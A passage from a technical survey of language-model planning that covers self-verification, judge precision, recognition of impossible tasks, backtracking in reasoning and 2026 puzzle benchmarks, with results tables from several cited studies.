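Statisticians call this share the judge's precision. Because invalid plans outnumber valid ones four to one here, halving the false acceptances would raise precision from 43% to 60%, while accepting every valid plan instead of 90% of them would raise it only to 45%. On a harder task, where only 2% of proposed plans are valid, the same judge's precision would be under 6%. False acceptances therefore lower precision most on tightly coupled tasks, if few of the model's proposals are valid.

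More attempts don't solve this problem. If the model writes an independent plan after each rejection, the loop will eventually accept one, but the chance that the accepted plan is valid stays at 43%. A sound judge accepts only valid plans, so its false rejections only lengthen the search. If such a judge rejects half of the valid plans, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an accepted plan, and fifteen attempts have a 79% chance.

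### GPT-4 as its own judge

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) cast more doubt on this loop than any other study. The researchers did not think the theoretical argument applied, because if a model works mostly by approximate retrieval, a problem's difficulty for an algorithm is a poor guide to its difficulty for the model.

They tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task whose solutions a program can check. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The planning tasks came from Blocksworld, where a hand restacks blocks one at a time, and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading names for the actions and facts. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage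 of 100 tasks solved in each domain.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier names the first error | Sound verifier, 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. To find out why, the researchers separately tested whether GPT-4 could tell valid answers from invalid ones, say what was wrong, and use a correct criticism.

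GPT-4 judged graph colourings with 72.4% accuracy, while rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. It rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings and accepted 25 of 382 invalid ones. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted were valid, so an accepted colouring was less likely to be valid than one picked at random. In the loop of generating and checking colourings, GPT-4 discarded its correct colourings and ended with later, worse ones.

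In Blocksworld, the model rejected 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones. This was much more accurate, but about a third of the plans it accepted were still invalid.

Its criticisms were unreliable too. It objected to links that did not exist in the network and was wrong about whether an action's conditions were met. When the researchers gave it only correct expressions in the Game of 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it rejected some that it had just calculated correctly.

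To test whether criticism helps, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's judgements with those of a sound program, which either told the model only that its answer was wrong, named the first error, or listed every error. In the Game of 24 and graph colouring, the extra detail made almost no difference. They then removed the feedback and asked the same question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer. This kept most of the improvement, and with 25 attempts it beat every form of feedback in three of the four domains. They conclude that the gains come largely from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier to choose among them. They recommend LLM-Modulo, in which models propose plans and outside programs check them.

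The Blocksworld results fit this conclusion less well. Accuracy reached 87% when the program identified the first faulty action, 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong, and 72% with 25 separate attempts. Accurate criticism seems to have been quite useful there, even though GPT-4 often couldn't produce it.

### Checking one action at a time

A Google DeepMind team later got a much better result from a model of the same period. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) ran the self-critique loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5% with no outside verifier, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. A perfect verifier in the same loop would have given 91.5%.

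The instructions to the judge account for much of this. For every action in the plan, the model had to look up the preconditions (the facts that must be true before the action can happen), check them, apply the action and write down the resulting state. On a separate set of 1,000 tasks with up to seven blocks, the researchers removed parts of these instructions one after another. Accuracy was about 56% before any self-critique.

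| Instructions to the judge | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules of Blocksworld, the procedure above, and an order to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the order to verify every action | 57.5% |

The last version still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but it produced almost no improvement. The full procedure replaces one question about the whole plan with a series of small ones, each of which the model can answer by comparing an action with the state it has just written down.

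GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, each improved by more than 20 points with the same method, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. The remaining errors were mostly false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on graph colouring.

Better checking helps only if the model sometimes proposes a valid plan. In Logistics, a task of delivering packages by truck and plane, self-critique raised accuracy from 60.7% to 93.2%. On a harder version with up to eight packages, self-critique raised it from 18.9% to 32.8%, and even a perfect verifier would have raised it only to 38.8%.

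Self-checking is also easier on these tasks in one respect, because their rules are complete and fit in the instructions, whereas a travel agent has to check some unwritten conditions.

Theoretical work also suggests that the difficulty lies in keeping track of the state. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether a transformer, the kind of neural network used in most language models, can learn from short plans to verify longer ones. They proved that it can if every action always changes each fact it affects. Suppose an agent can book a ticket only when it has none and cancel only when it has one. If it starts with no ticket, it ends with one exactly when the plan has one more booking than cancellations, so the verifier only has to count.

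Counting can fail if the agent may also book when it already has a ticket, which has no effect. After "book, book, cancel", there is one more booking than cancellation, but the agent has no ticket. The verifier has to find the last action that changed whether the agent had a ticket, and the theory predicts that transformers will not learn to do this reliably on plans much longer than those in their training. The same problem arises in some domains where an action's effect depends on the current state, such as pressing a button that turns a light on if it is off and off if it is on. Experiments on several planning domains agreed with the theory.

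The theory covers judging a plan from its list of actions alone. Writing out the state after every action, as Gemini did, presumably avoids part of the difficulty, because the model no longer has to work out the current state from the whole history.

### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models as judges. It tests 37 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. Two of the sets, Sudoku and a logic problem called 3SAT, are constraint satisfaction problems, but none is a planning benchmark.

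The researchers measure a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is its precision minus the share of proposed answers that were correct. In the example where 20% of the plans are valid, the judge's precision is 43%, so the gain is 23 percentage points. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of models, letting one model try up to ten times until the other accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

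Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. They accepted each other's mistakes more often when their answers were more similar. Training that made the Qwen models better at reasoning also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, although it improved their judgement of other families' answers.

One possible explanation is that a model misunderstands a condition while planning, then misunderstands it again when it checks the plan. *Verification Mirage* (2026) supports this with a study of questions about medical images. It compared how often six models accepted wrong answers, adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

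Another explanation for the low gains is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If the first pass has already corrected the errors the model can find, a second pass by the same model will add little. But the phrases don't show whether those checks caught anything, so the low gains could be due to effective checking during the first pass, errors that the model misses both times, or both.

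Judges also improved results more on Sudoku, 3SAT and school mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Travel plans contain both kinds of problem. A model can detect two overlapping visits from the times in the plan, but it would have to recheck the source to detect a wrongly copied ticket price, because the total may still add up.

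An agent that judges its own work poorly also gains less from making several attempts. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had solved the task. Similarly, Stechly and colleagues found that repeated guessing worked only because a sound program chose among the guesses.

### Errors that cause trouble later

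Some mistakes produce no error message when the agent makes them. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad on the same unwashed board. Every action works, but the salad is unsafe. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, call this a latent failure, in contrast to an immediate failure, such as trying to chop something without holding a knife. A latent failure is irreversible if no later action can fix it.

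They built a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects, and asked six models to write complete plans for 100 recipes. A program ran each plan step by step, recording actions that could not take place and tracking less visible changes such as contamination. At the end, it checked for problems such as unsafe food and appliances left on.

The researchers compared ordinary plans with plans made using two kinds of self-checking. In the first kind, the model wrote a full draft, reviewed it against a checklist and corrected it once. In the second, which they call counterfactual foresight, the model predicted how each action would change the kitchen, looked for hazards and revised the action if necessary before committing to it. The table gives the percentage of plans with failures.

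| Model | Any failure: no check | Any: final review | Any: foresight | Latent failure: no check | Latent: final review | Latent: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 65 | 46 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 56 | 48 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 73 | 76 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 74 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
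| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

Checking each step and reviewing the finished plan both helped the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, considerably. The researchers conclude that checking each step works better, but for these two models that is true only of immediate failures. The final review did about as well on latent failures, and left slightly fewer plans with them. Its checklist mentioned food safety and appliances, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model which hazards to look for.

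Tests on GPT-5.4 with parts of the foresight method show that immediate and latent failures need different checks. When the model only tracked the state, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed at about 1.1. For example, a model can record that a cutting board has touched raw chicken without checking whether the board will contaminate the salad. When the model only checked for hazards, latent failures halved, while immediate failures barely changed.

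Feedback from the simulated kitchen did not replace these checks. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a common agent design that alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan because the simulator reported them, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator did not report latent failures, and the extra actions the agent took to correct other mistakes created more opportunities for hazards.

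Foresight is one of the few methods here that examine a partial plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides another test, with 4,209 planning cases. In some, the model writes a whole plan. In others, it receives the first part of a recorded run, including the tools' results, and chooses the next one to three actions. A language model scores the answers.

Six openly available models reviewed and revised their own answers for whole plans and partly completed runs. When they had a list of common error types to guide them, the share of whole plans they got right rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. On partly completed runs, self-review usually lowered accuracy. In twelve comparisons, covering each model with and without the list, accuracy fell in ten, by up to 17 points, stayed the same in one and rose by less than a point in the other.

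False rejections may explain much of this difference. The models' first answers were right for only 9–31% of whole plans but for 60–79% of next steps, so when they reviewed next steps they had many more chances to reject a correct answer. Sun and colleagues likewise attribute the losses to over-correction. Comments from a separate critic never lowered accuracy on these cases and raised it by up to 9 points, so it was possible to check the decisions.

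In the experiments by Stechly, by Bohnet and by Lu and Teehan, models judged finished answers. *SIMMER*'s foresight test and the partly completed runs are more relevant to dead ends, but they measured the actions a model chose after checking, not whether it could tell a partial plan it can still complete from one it can't.

### Recognising that no plan exists

Sometimes a correct check finds that the task has no solution. Sun and colleagues altered each of 100 solvable tasks in four ways to make 400 impossible ones, then counted how often each model refused.

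| Why the task is impossible | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Range for 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting conditions | The answer needs a signature from a tool that is offline | 80% | 72% | 65% | 60–80% |
| Missing information | The request refers to a restaurant discussed in a meeting that the agent has no record of | 40% | 19% | 43% | 6–65% |
| Missing tool | The user accepts only a tool's count, and there is no counting tool | 75% | 16% | 65% | 2–75% |
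| Missing image | The request is about a picture that the agent did not receive | 89% | 53% | 16% | 11–89% |

The models generally did best when the request itself described the obstacle. For the tasks with conflicting conditions, the researchers told the model that generated them to state explicitly that the job could not be done without the unavailable tool or data. These tasks therefore test whether an agent takes a stated obstacle seriously, not whether it can discover that several individually reasonable conditions are incompatible. Even the best model failed to refuse one in five of them.

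Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) do test this in *BANGLAPLAN*, a newer benchmark written in Bangla. It contains 744 solvable and 256 impossible problems about scheduling, travel, allocation and other everyday tasks. The researchers made the impossible ones by changing a single number or rule until no solution remained, often by a small margin. In one, a student can start printing an exam card at 8:00, which takes ten minutes, and then needs 25 minutes to reach the exam. The student can arrive in time if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30.

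| Model, October 2026 | Impossible problems recognised | Solvable problems wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning effort | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |

Without reasoning, Qwen recognised most of the impossible problems, but it also labelled so many solvable ones impossible that only about 35% of its "impossible" verdicts were right. With reasoning, about 94% were right.

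These scores are far better than those of the older models, but the tests were also different. Unlike an agent that has to gather its own information, a model tested on *BANGLAPLAN* gets every fact in the problem, and the answer form asks whether a solution exists, which reminds the model that there may be none.

Recognising an impossible task is closely related to recognising a dead end, because any partial plan becomes a new task if its decisions are treated as fixed conditions. For example, "Plan this day with the museum at 10:00" is an impossible task, and a model that recognises this could reject the 10:00 slot before choosing a time for lunch. GPT-6.1 Sol's results suggest that strong models could do this for small problems if an agent asked them after each decision whether the plan can still be completed.

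It is less clear how far this would extend. Masud and colleagues found that harder problems reduced success at constructing plans more than success at recognizing impossible tasks. GPT-6 Luna's share of correct plans fell from 96.0% on easy problems to 69.0% on hard ones. One reason may be that a short calculation, like the one for the exam gate, can prove a problem impossible even when it contains many other facts, but some dead ends may have no such short proof.

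## Do language models backtrack when they reason, and can they be trained to?

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, often with sentences such as "Wait, let me try again." These show that the model has dropped one idea for another, but not that it is searching systematically, which would require keeping track of what it has ruled out and continuing until it has covered the alternatives.

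The day trip has 48 complete plans, three of them valid. A program that tries the plans without repeating any finds a valid one within 46 attempts, and if none were valid, it could report that after 48. A planner that picks a plan at random each time and keeps no record has a 5% chance of finding nothing in 46 attempts, and it can never establish that a task is impossible.

### What systematic search requires

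Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) define this distinction formally in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*. They describe a problem as a set of states, a rule for which states can follow which, a starting state and a set of goals. In the day trip, a state would be a partial plan and a goal would be a valid complete plan. A model's reasoning is a path through the states, and they call the path systematic if it has three properties.

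- **Validity:** every step leads to a state that the rules allow from the one before.
- **Effectiveness:** the path reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity:** every state on the path is needed, so that cutting it out would break the path or lose a goal or a dead end that the search had reached.

Under the second property, effectiveness, no search of a task without a solution counts as systematic, even one that tries every option and correctly reports that all of them fail. The definition works better if effectiveness means reaching a goal whenever one exists.

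The researchers name eight ways in which a model's reasoning can fall short. The examples here use the day trip.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The model considers something outside the problem | Museum entry at 11:00, which the museum doesn't offer |
| Procedure omission | It skips options or stops too early | It never tries the 13:30 slot |
| Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong earlier state, or to a corrupted one | It reopens the museum decision but loses the gallery time it had already fixed |
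| State revisitation | It repeats something it has already tried | It tests lunch at 13:00 a second time |
| Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same steps until it runs out of space | It alternates between lunch at 13:00 and 13:30 |
| State staleness | It reasons from facts that have changed | It moves the museum visit but still assumes it ends at 12:00 |
| Execution error | It miscalculates or misreads | It works out that two hours from 13:30 is 15:00 |
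| Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer contradicts its reasoning | It finds that 10:00 fails, then books 10:00 |

To find these errors, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli set eight small computing tasks, each with a known correct procedure. The models had to write every step in a fixed format, so that a program could compare the steps with the procedure. In a Game of 24 with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 again and again. Another went round the same two attempts 90 times and used up its whole allowance of text. (One answer is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).)

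They measured how performance changes with problem size on one task, listing every distinct ordering of a set of items that includes duplicates. They tested OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the smaller models declined faster. A longer list also gives a model more chances to make a mistake while writing it out, so the decline may not be due entirely to poor search. These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

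### Why small omissions add up

The same paper gives a simple formula for how much wandering reduces the chance of finding a solution. Suppose a solution lies *d* decisions deep, with two options at each decision. A systematic searcher with enough time will find it, but a wandering one sometimes overlooks a branch and never returns to it. Let *q* be the chance that the wandering searcher keeps the branch it needs at any one decision.

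To reach one particular solution, the searcher has to keep the right branch every time, so the chances multiply to *q*^(*d*−1). It misses that solution with probability 1 − *q*^(*d*−1), and misses all of *m* solutions with that probability raised to the power *m*. This gives

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.95, a searcher that loses the branch it needs one time in twenty does as follows.

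| Depth *d* | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

When a problem has ten solutions, the searcher almost always succeeds up to a depth of 20, and then its success rate collapses. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli warn that benchmarks made of shallow problems can therefore hide the weakness. Tightly coupled tasks have few solutions, so they are closer to the middle column, where the decline starts at once. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If the searcher loses the branch one time in a hundred, its success rate with one solution at depth 100 rises from 0.6% to 37%, but at depth 500 it is below 1%.

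The formula is an idealisation, and the researchers did not fit it to any model's behaviour. Strictly, the exponent for a tree with *d* decisions should be *d*, but this correction makes little difference. More seriously, the formula treats the solutions as independent, although two solutions that share their early decisions are often lost together.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success in the same way as extra solutions. If there is a way to recognise the right answer, ten independent attempts at a problem with one solution succeed as often as one attempt at a problem with ten solutions. A model that wanders can therefore do well on shallow problems by starting again several times.

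### Is more written backtracking better?

*The Shape of Overthinking* (May 2026) gives a reason not to treat phrases like "wait" as a sign of good search. It examines 6,000 pieces of reasoning that Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more revision, and more bursts of backtracking late in the text, than reasoning that ended in a right one. The same pattern appeared in 11 other combinations of model and problem set. Hard problems may cause both the revisions and the errors, so this doesn't prove that revising does harm, but it does mean that a model can revise a great deal without getting closer to the right answer.

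*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that in models trained on the output of other reasoning models, an opening word such as "Okay" or "Alright" consistently triggered backtracking. The responses became much longer, contained more checks and did better on mathematics benchmarks. Whether the models backtracked or reasoned straight ahead correlated with irrelevant features of the wording, not with the structure of the problem. By default, they backtracked too much on factual questions, where it lowered accuracy, and too little on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped.

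A planner should backtrack when it finds a conflict, but these models seem to have learned backtracking partly as a style of writing, which they adopt or drop for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Learning from searches or from solutions

A model that can make several separate attempts may not need to learn to backtrack. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using small models trained from scratch on two games.

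In Countdown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. There are 24 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers and four operations), then 12, then 4, which makes 1,152 paths. The other game was Sudoku. Its puzzles were hard and started with about 20 of their 81 cells filled.

For each game, the researchers trained two kinds of model. The backtracking model learned from records of a search program that used chronological backtracking, including its failed branches. The direct model learned only from the correct solutions in those records. The researchers then compared the two on 200 new problems, using equal amounts of computation. The backtracking model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The direct model made many short, separate attempts, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

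The direct model did better on Countdown, and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to search depth. Countdown takes three steps, while these Sudoku puzzles have about 60 empty cells. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete three steps without error 86% of the time, but sixty steps only 5% of the time. Starting again after an error in the last cell also discards all the correct cells, whereas backtracking can keep most of them.

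They give two reasons why backtracking did badly on Countdown. The first is that the model copied the way the search program searched. It took more wrong turns on problems where the program had taken more, while the direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts and seemed to have found a more efficient method. The program solved only 57% of the training problems, and the backtracking model came close to that ceiling. Increasing the model's size, up to 144 million parameters, did not help it on Countdown, though it helped the direct model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies raised the ceiling somewhat, but the model still didn't beat the direct one.

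The other reason is that a model that has to write out every step of a search may not learn to do any of the steps internally. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the training records, the backtracking model caught up with the direct model.

They then continued training the Countdown models by reinforcement learning, which has a model try problems and strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test problems at the longest length, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its searches looked less like the program's. The direct model solved more problems on its first attempt, just over 40%, but its attempts became so alike that making more of them added little.

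Qin and colleagues conclude that learning to backtrack prepares a model to benefit from reinforcement learning. That may well be right, although reinforcement learning only raised the backtracking model to the level the direct model had reached before any such training. They also ran this part of the experiment only on Countdown, not on the game where backtracking had the advantage. The direct approach also needs a way to pick out a correct attempt, which is easy in these games but not in every task.

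### Teaching a model when to go back

In both approaches, the model can only add text. When it writes "wait", the abandoned step stays in its context, and everything it writes afterwards is conditioned on that step. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model something closer to real backtracking, which removes the wrong step.

Half of the training data for Countdown consists of problems with correct solutions. In the other half, each example contains a problem, the correct beginning of a solution, one wrong step, and a special marker that means "go back". For example, with the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10 and the target 62, a correct solution is 45 − 39 = 6, 10 × 6 = 60, 2 + 60 = 62. The matching error example has 45 − 39 = 6, then 39 + 6 = 45, then the marker, because the first step already used the 39. Other wrong steps contain arithmetic errors, or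 are legal but lead away from the target.

Training minimises a loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the desired text. Here it has three parts, each averaged over the examples:

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*u* | *x*) − log *p*(β | *x*, *u*, *e*).

Here *x* is the problem, *y* its full solution, *u* the correct beginning, *e* the wrong step and β the marker. The first two terms teach the model to write correct steps, and the third teaches it to write the marker after a wrong step. No term rewards the model for writing *e*, so it learns to recognise the mistake without learning to make it.

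When the trained model solves a new problem, a search procedure uses the markers.

1. **Expand.** The model writes *N* continuations. Those without a marker become candidates.
2. **Go back.** The procedure takes about √*N* of the continuations with a marker, removes the last step from each, and has the model continue from there. It repeats this up to *b* times.
3. **Select.** It returns the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability.

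Yang and colleagues presented the final version of the work at the AAAI conference in 2026. It reports these results for a one-billion-parameter model, on targets that had appeared in training with different numbers.

| Training and method | Countdown accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.60% |
| Both halves of the data, one answer | 28.92% |
| Both halves, *N* = 32, no going back (*b* = 0) | 70.66% |
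| Both halves, *N* = 32, going back once (*b* = 1) | 73.54% |

The paper's headline gain of over 40% is in percentage points. Accuracy rose by 44.9 points, from 28.60% to 73.54%, which is a relative increase of 157%. The gain for a three-billion-parameter model was 34.8 points.

Most of the gain came from setting aside continuations that the model had marked as wrong, not from going back. This is all the procedure does when *b* = 0, and it accounts for 42.1 of the 44.9 points. One round of going back added 2.9, and further rounds added little because the new continuations were too similar to each other. Yang and colleagues say that the marker works as a built-in check on whether a solution is on track. It worked better than the separate scoring model they tried, which reached 41% at best and got worse when it had more answers to choose from. The method therefore also shows that training on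 labelled errors can teach a model to recognise its own errors on a narrow task.

Results on mazes were similar. For 30-by-30 grids, training on both halves of the data raised single-answer accuracy from 50.8% to 83.0%. With eight continuations, accuracy rose to 91.8% without backtracking and 91.9% with it.

In the last stage, the researchers had the model solve the training problems by search, then retrained it on its correct answers. After three rounds, it scored 79.6% on Countdown with a single direct answer of about 34 tokens, higher than it had scored with search. Answers found with *b* = 1 made much better training material than those found with *b* = 0, so backtracking was more useful for producing training data than during the test. The final model mostly avoids wrong steps, so it rarely needs to correct them. That may be the better outcome for Countdown, where an ordinary program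 can try all 1,152 paths instantly. The result doesn't show whether the method would work on tasks with long searches, where even a good model will sometimes reach a dead end.

### Changing an answer without writing anything

Counting written revisions can also miss revisions that a model makes before it writes anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers many times before it produces a word. Researchers can stop Huginn after any pass and read the answer it would give at that point.

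They did this for 30 passes on each of 260 questions with four possible answers. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three passes in a row, then switched to another for at least three, and ended on the second. Asked what starfish are, it first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". In 72% of such switches, the answer it gave up was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

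The new answer was correct in 52% of the reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in those without. This must be a relative difference, since a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy without a reversal at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison doesn't show that reversing improved accuracy, because the two groups contain different questions.

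The study tested one small model of an unusual design, and choosing between four answers is much simpler than withdrawing one decision from a plan and keeping the rest. But it shows that a model can change course with no trace in its text, so a short explanation without a "wait" is weak evidence that the model considered no alternatives.

### Does writing from left to right cause early commitment?

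Ordinary language models write from left to right and can't change a token once they have produced it. Yang and colleagues argue that this prevents genuine backtracking, because the model has to treat everything it has written as settled. A diffusion language model instead starts with a block of masked or scrambled text and improves the whole block over several passes, so it can revise the beginning to fit the end.

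Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM Agent*, compared the two kinds of model inside the same web-research agent. They gave one Huawei model of each kind, both with about seven billion parameters, the same agent training, tools and limits. They tested both on 110 questions from BrowseComp-zh, a Chinese benchmark whose answers take many searches to find.

Both agents answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. The diffusion agent used slightly fewer tool calls (6.7 against 7.5 on average) and took over 30% less time. On the questions that both answered correctly, it made an average of 2 corrections after a conflict, compared with 11 for the left-to-right agent.

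The agents also succeeded on different kinds of question. Zhen and colleagues give percentages for each kind, and only one way of dividing the 110 questions into those kinds is consistent with the percentages.

| Kind of question | Number | Left-to-right agent correct | Diffusion agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain in which each fact leads to the next | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Several separate conditions on one answer | 25 | 3 | 6 |
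| Scattered or conflicting evidence | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| An indirect description of the answer | 30 | 4 | 3 |

The second row is the closest to a tightly coupled plan. In one such example, the agent had to identify a medical scientist from clues about study abroad, a university, a student and a public health law. The left-to-right agent chose a candidate who fitted the first two clues, found several searches later that the student didn't fit, and returned to its earlier list. The diffusion agent searched for several clues together from the start and finished in a third of the time.

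One would expect this pattern if left-to-right writing leads to early commitment. But the diffusion agent's advantage in that row is three questions, and the counts of 2 and 11 corrections come from at most 17 questions. The two agents also started from different base models, whose earlier training may have differed in other ways.

Fewer corrections could also mean less checking. The diffusion agent's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right than the other agent's, and Zhen and colleagues suggest that this may be because it took fewer steps to verify them. It also produced unreadable tool calls in 6.4% of its runs, compared with 1.9% for the other agent. It can revise only the action it is currently writing. Once it has run a search, neither the search nor its result can be changed, as with the other agent, and it can still commit too early to a candidate from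 that search.

Writing from left to right may make an agent commit earlier and correct itself more often, but it did not make the agent less accurate overall in this experiment.

### Sudoku and other constraint puzzles in 2026

Puzzles give a cleaner test of search because the model has all the facts and a program can check the answer. Sudoku-Extreme is a set of 422,786 very hard test puzzles. According to *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), the puzzles are rated by how many times a classical solver has to backtrack.

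In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) gave some of these puzzles to leading language models in April and again in October. The models could reason at length but had to return only the finished grid.

| Model | Date | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 200 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 200 | 0% |
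| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | 50 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50 | 68% |

The October models ran at high reasoning effort, with up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle. The April settings may have allowed less reasoning, but a rise from zero to two thirds in six months is hard to explain by settings alone. A claim from early 2025 that language models can't carry out long searches now needs new evidence.

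Many of the October failures were unfinished searches. Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of its 50 puzzles and solved 27 of the 36 it answered. Technical errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's, some of them after running for most of an hour.

Most of the wrong grids repeated a digit in a row, column or box, which breaks the basic rules of Sudoku. GPT-6.1 Sol returned 12 such grids, GPT-6 Astra returned 4, and Opus 5.5 returned 3. Finding a repeated digit takes 27 short checks, one for each row, column and box, so these models either skipped the final check or noticed the problem and answered anyway.

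A language model trained only to write down the answer does far worse. Davis and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and their solutions, with no reasoning in between, and it solved none of 256 test puzzles. In a simpler version with 16 randomly chosen blank cells, a model trained the same way was right 56% of the time. With 32 blanks, accuracy fell to 9%.

The researchers' own system solves 99.999% of the full test set with about 800,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model's size. It lists the digits still possible for each cell, and a neural network repeatedly strikes out those it judges impossible. If that doesn't settle the puzzle, the system guesses a digit for one cell and continues. When the network detects a contradiction, the system restarts from the original puzzle, so it doesn't backtrack in the usual sense. It has learned to look ahead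 so well that it needs few guesses, and restarting takes little time. During an attempt, later steps can only shorten the explicit lists of possible digits, so earlier eliminations can't be lost. However, the system was trained for this one kind of puzzle and needs retraining for another.

In March, *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on a wider range of puzzles. Its 300 puzzles cover 20 types, including Sudoku and puzzles in which the player shades cells or draws a loop. In one mode, the model gives its whole solution at once. In the other, it works as an agent that can make moves, use a program to check whether the board breaks any rule, and reset the puzzle.

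OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in the first mode and 56.0% of them as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning rose from 0% to 30.0% on a set of 30 puzzles. With extended reasoning, it rose only from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles. Half of all agent runs took 29 turns or more, and the longest took 1,221. These are single runs on small samples, and technical errors ended around a third of GPT-5.2's runs in both modes.

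The second mode gives the agent an outside check, more time and more attempts, so the gain doesn't measure backtracking alone. The check reports only rules that the current board already breaks, so the agent still has to recognise dead ends itself and decide which moves to undo.

### When the agent also has to find the facts

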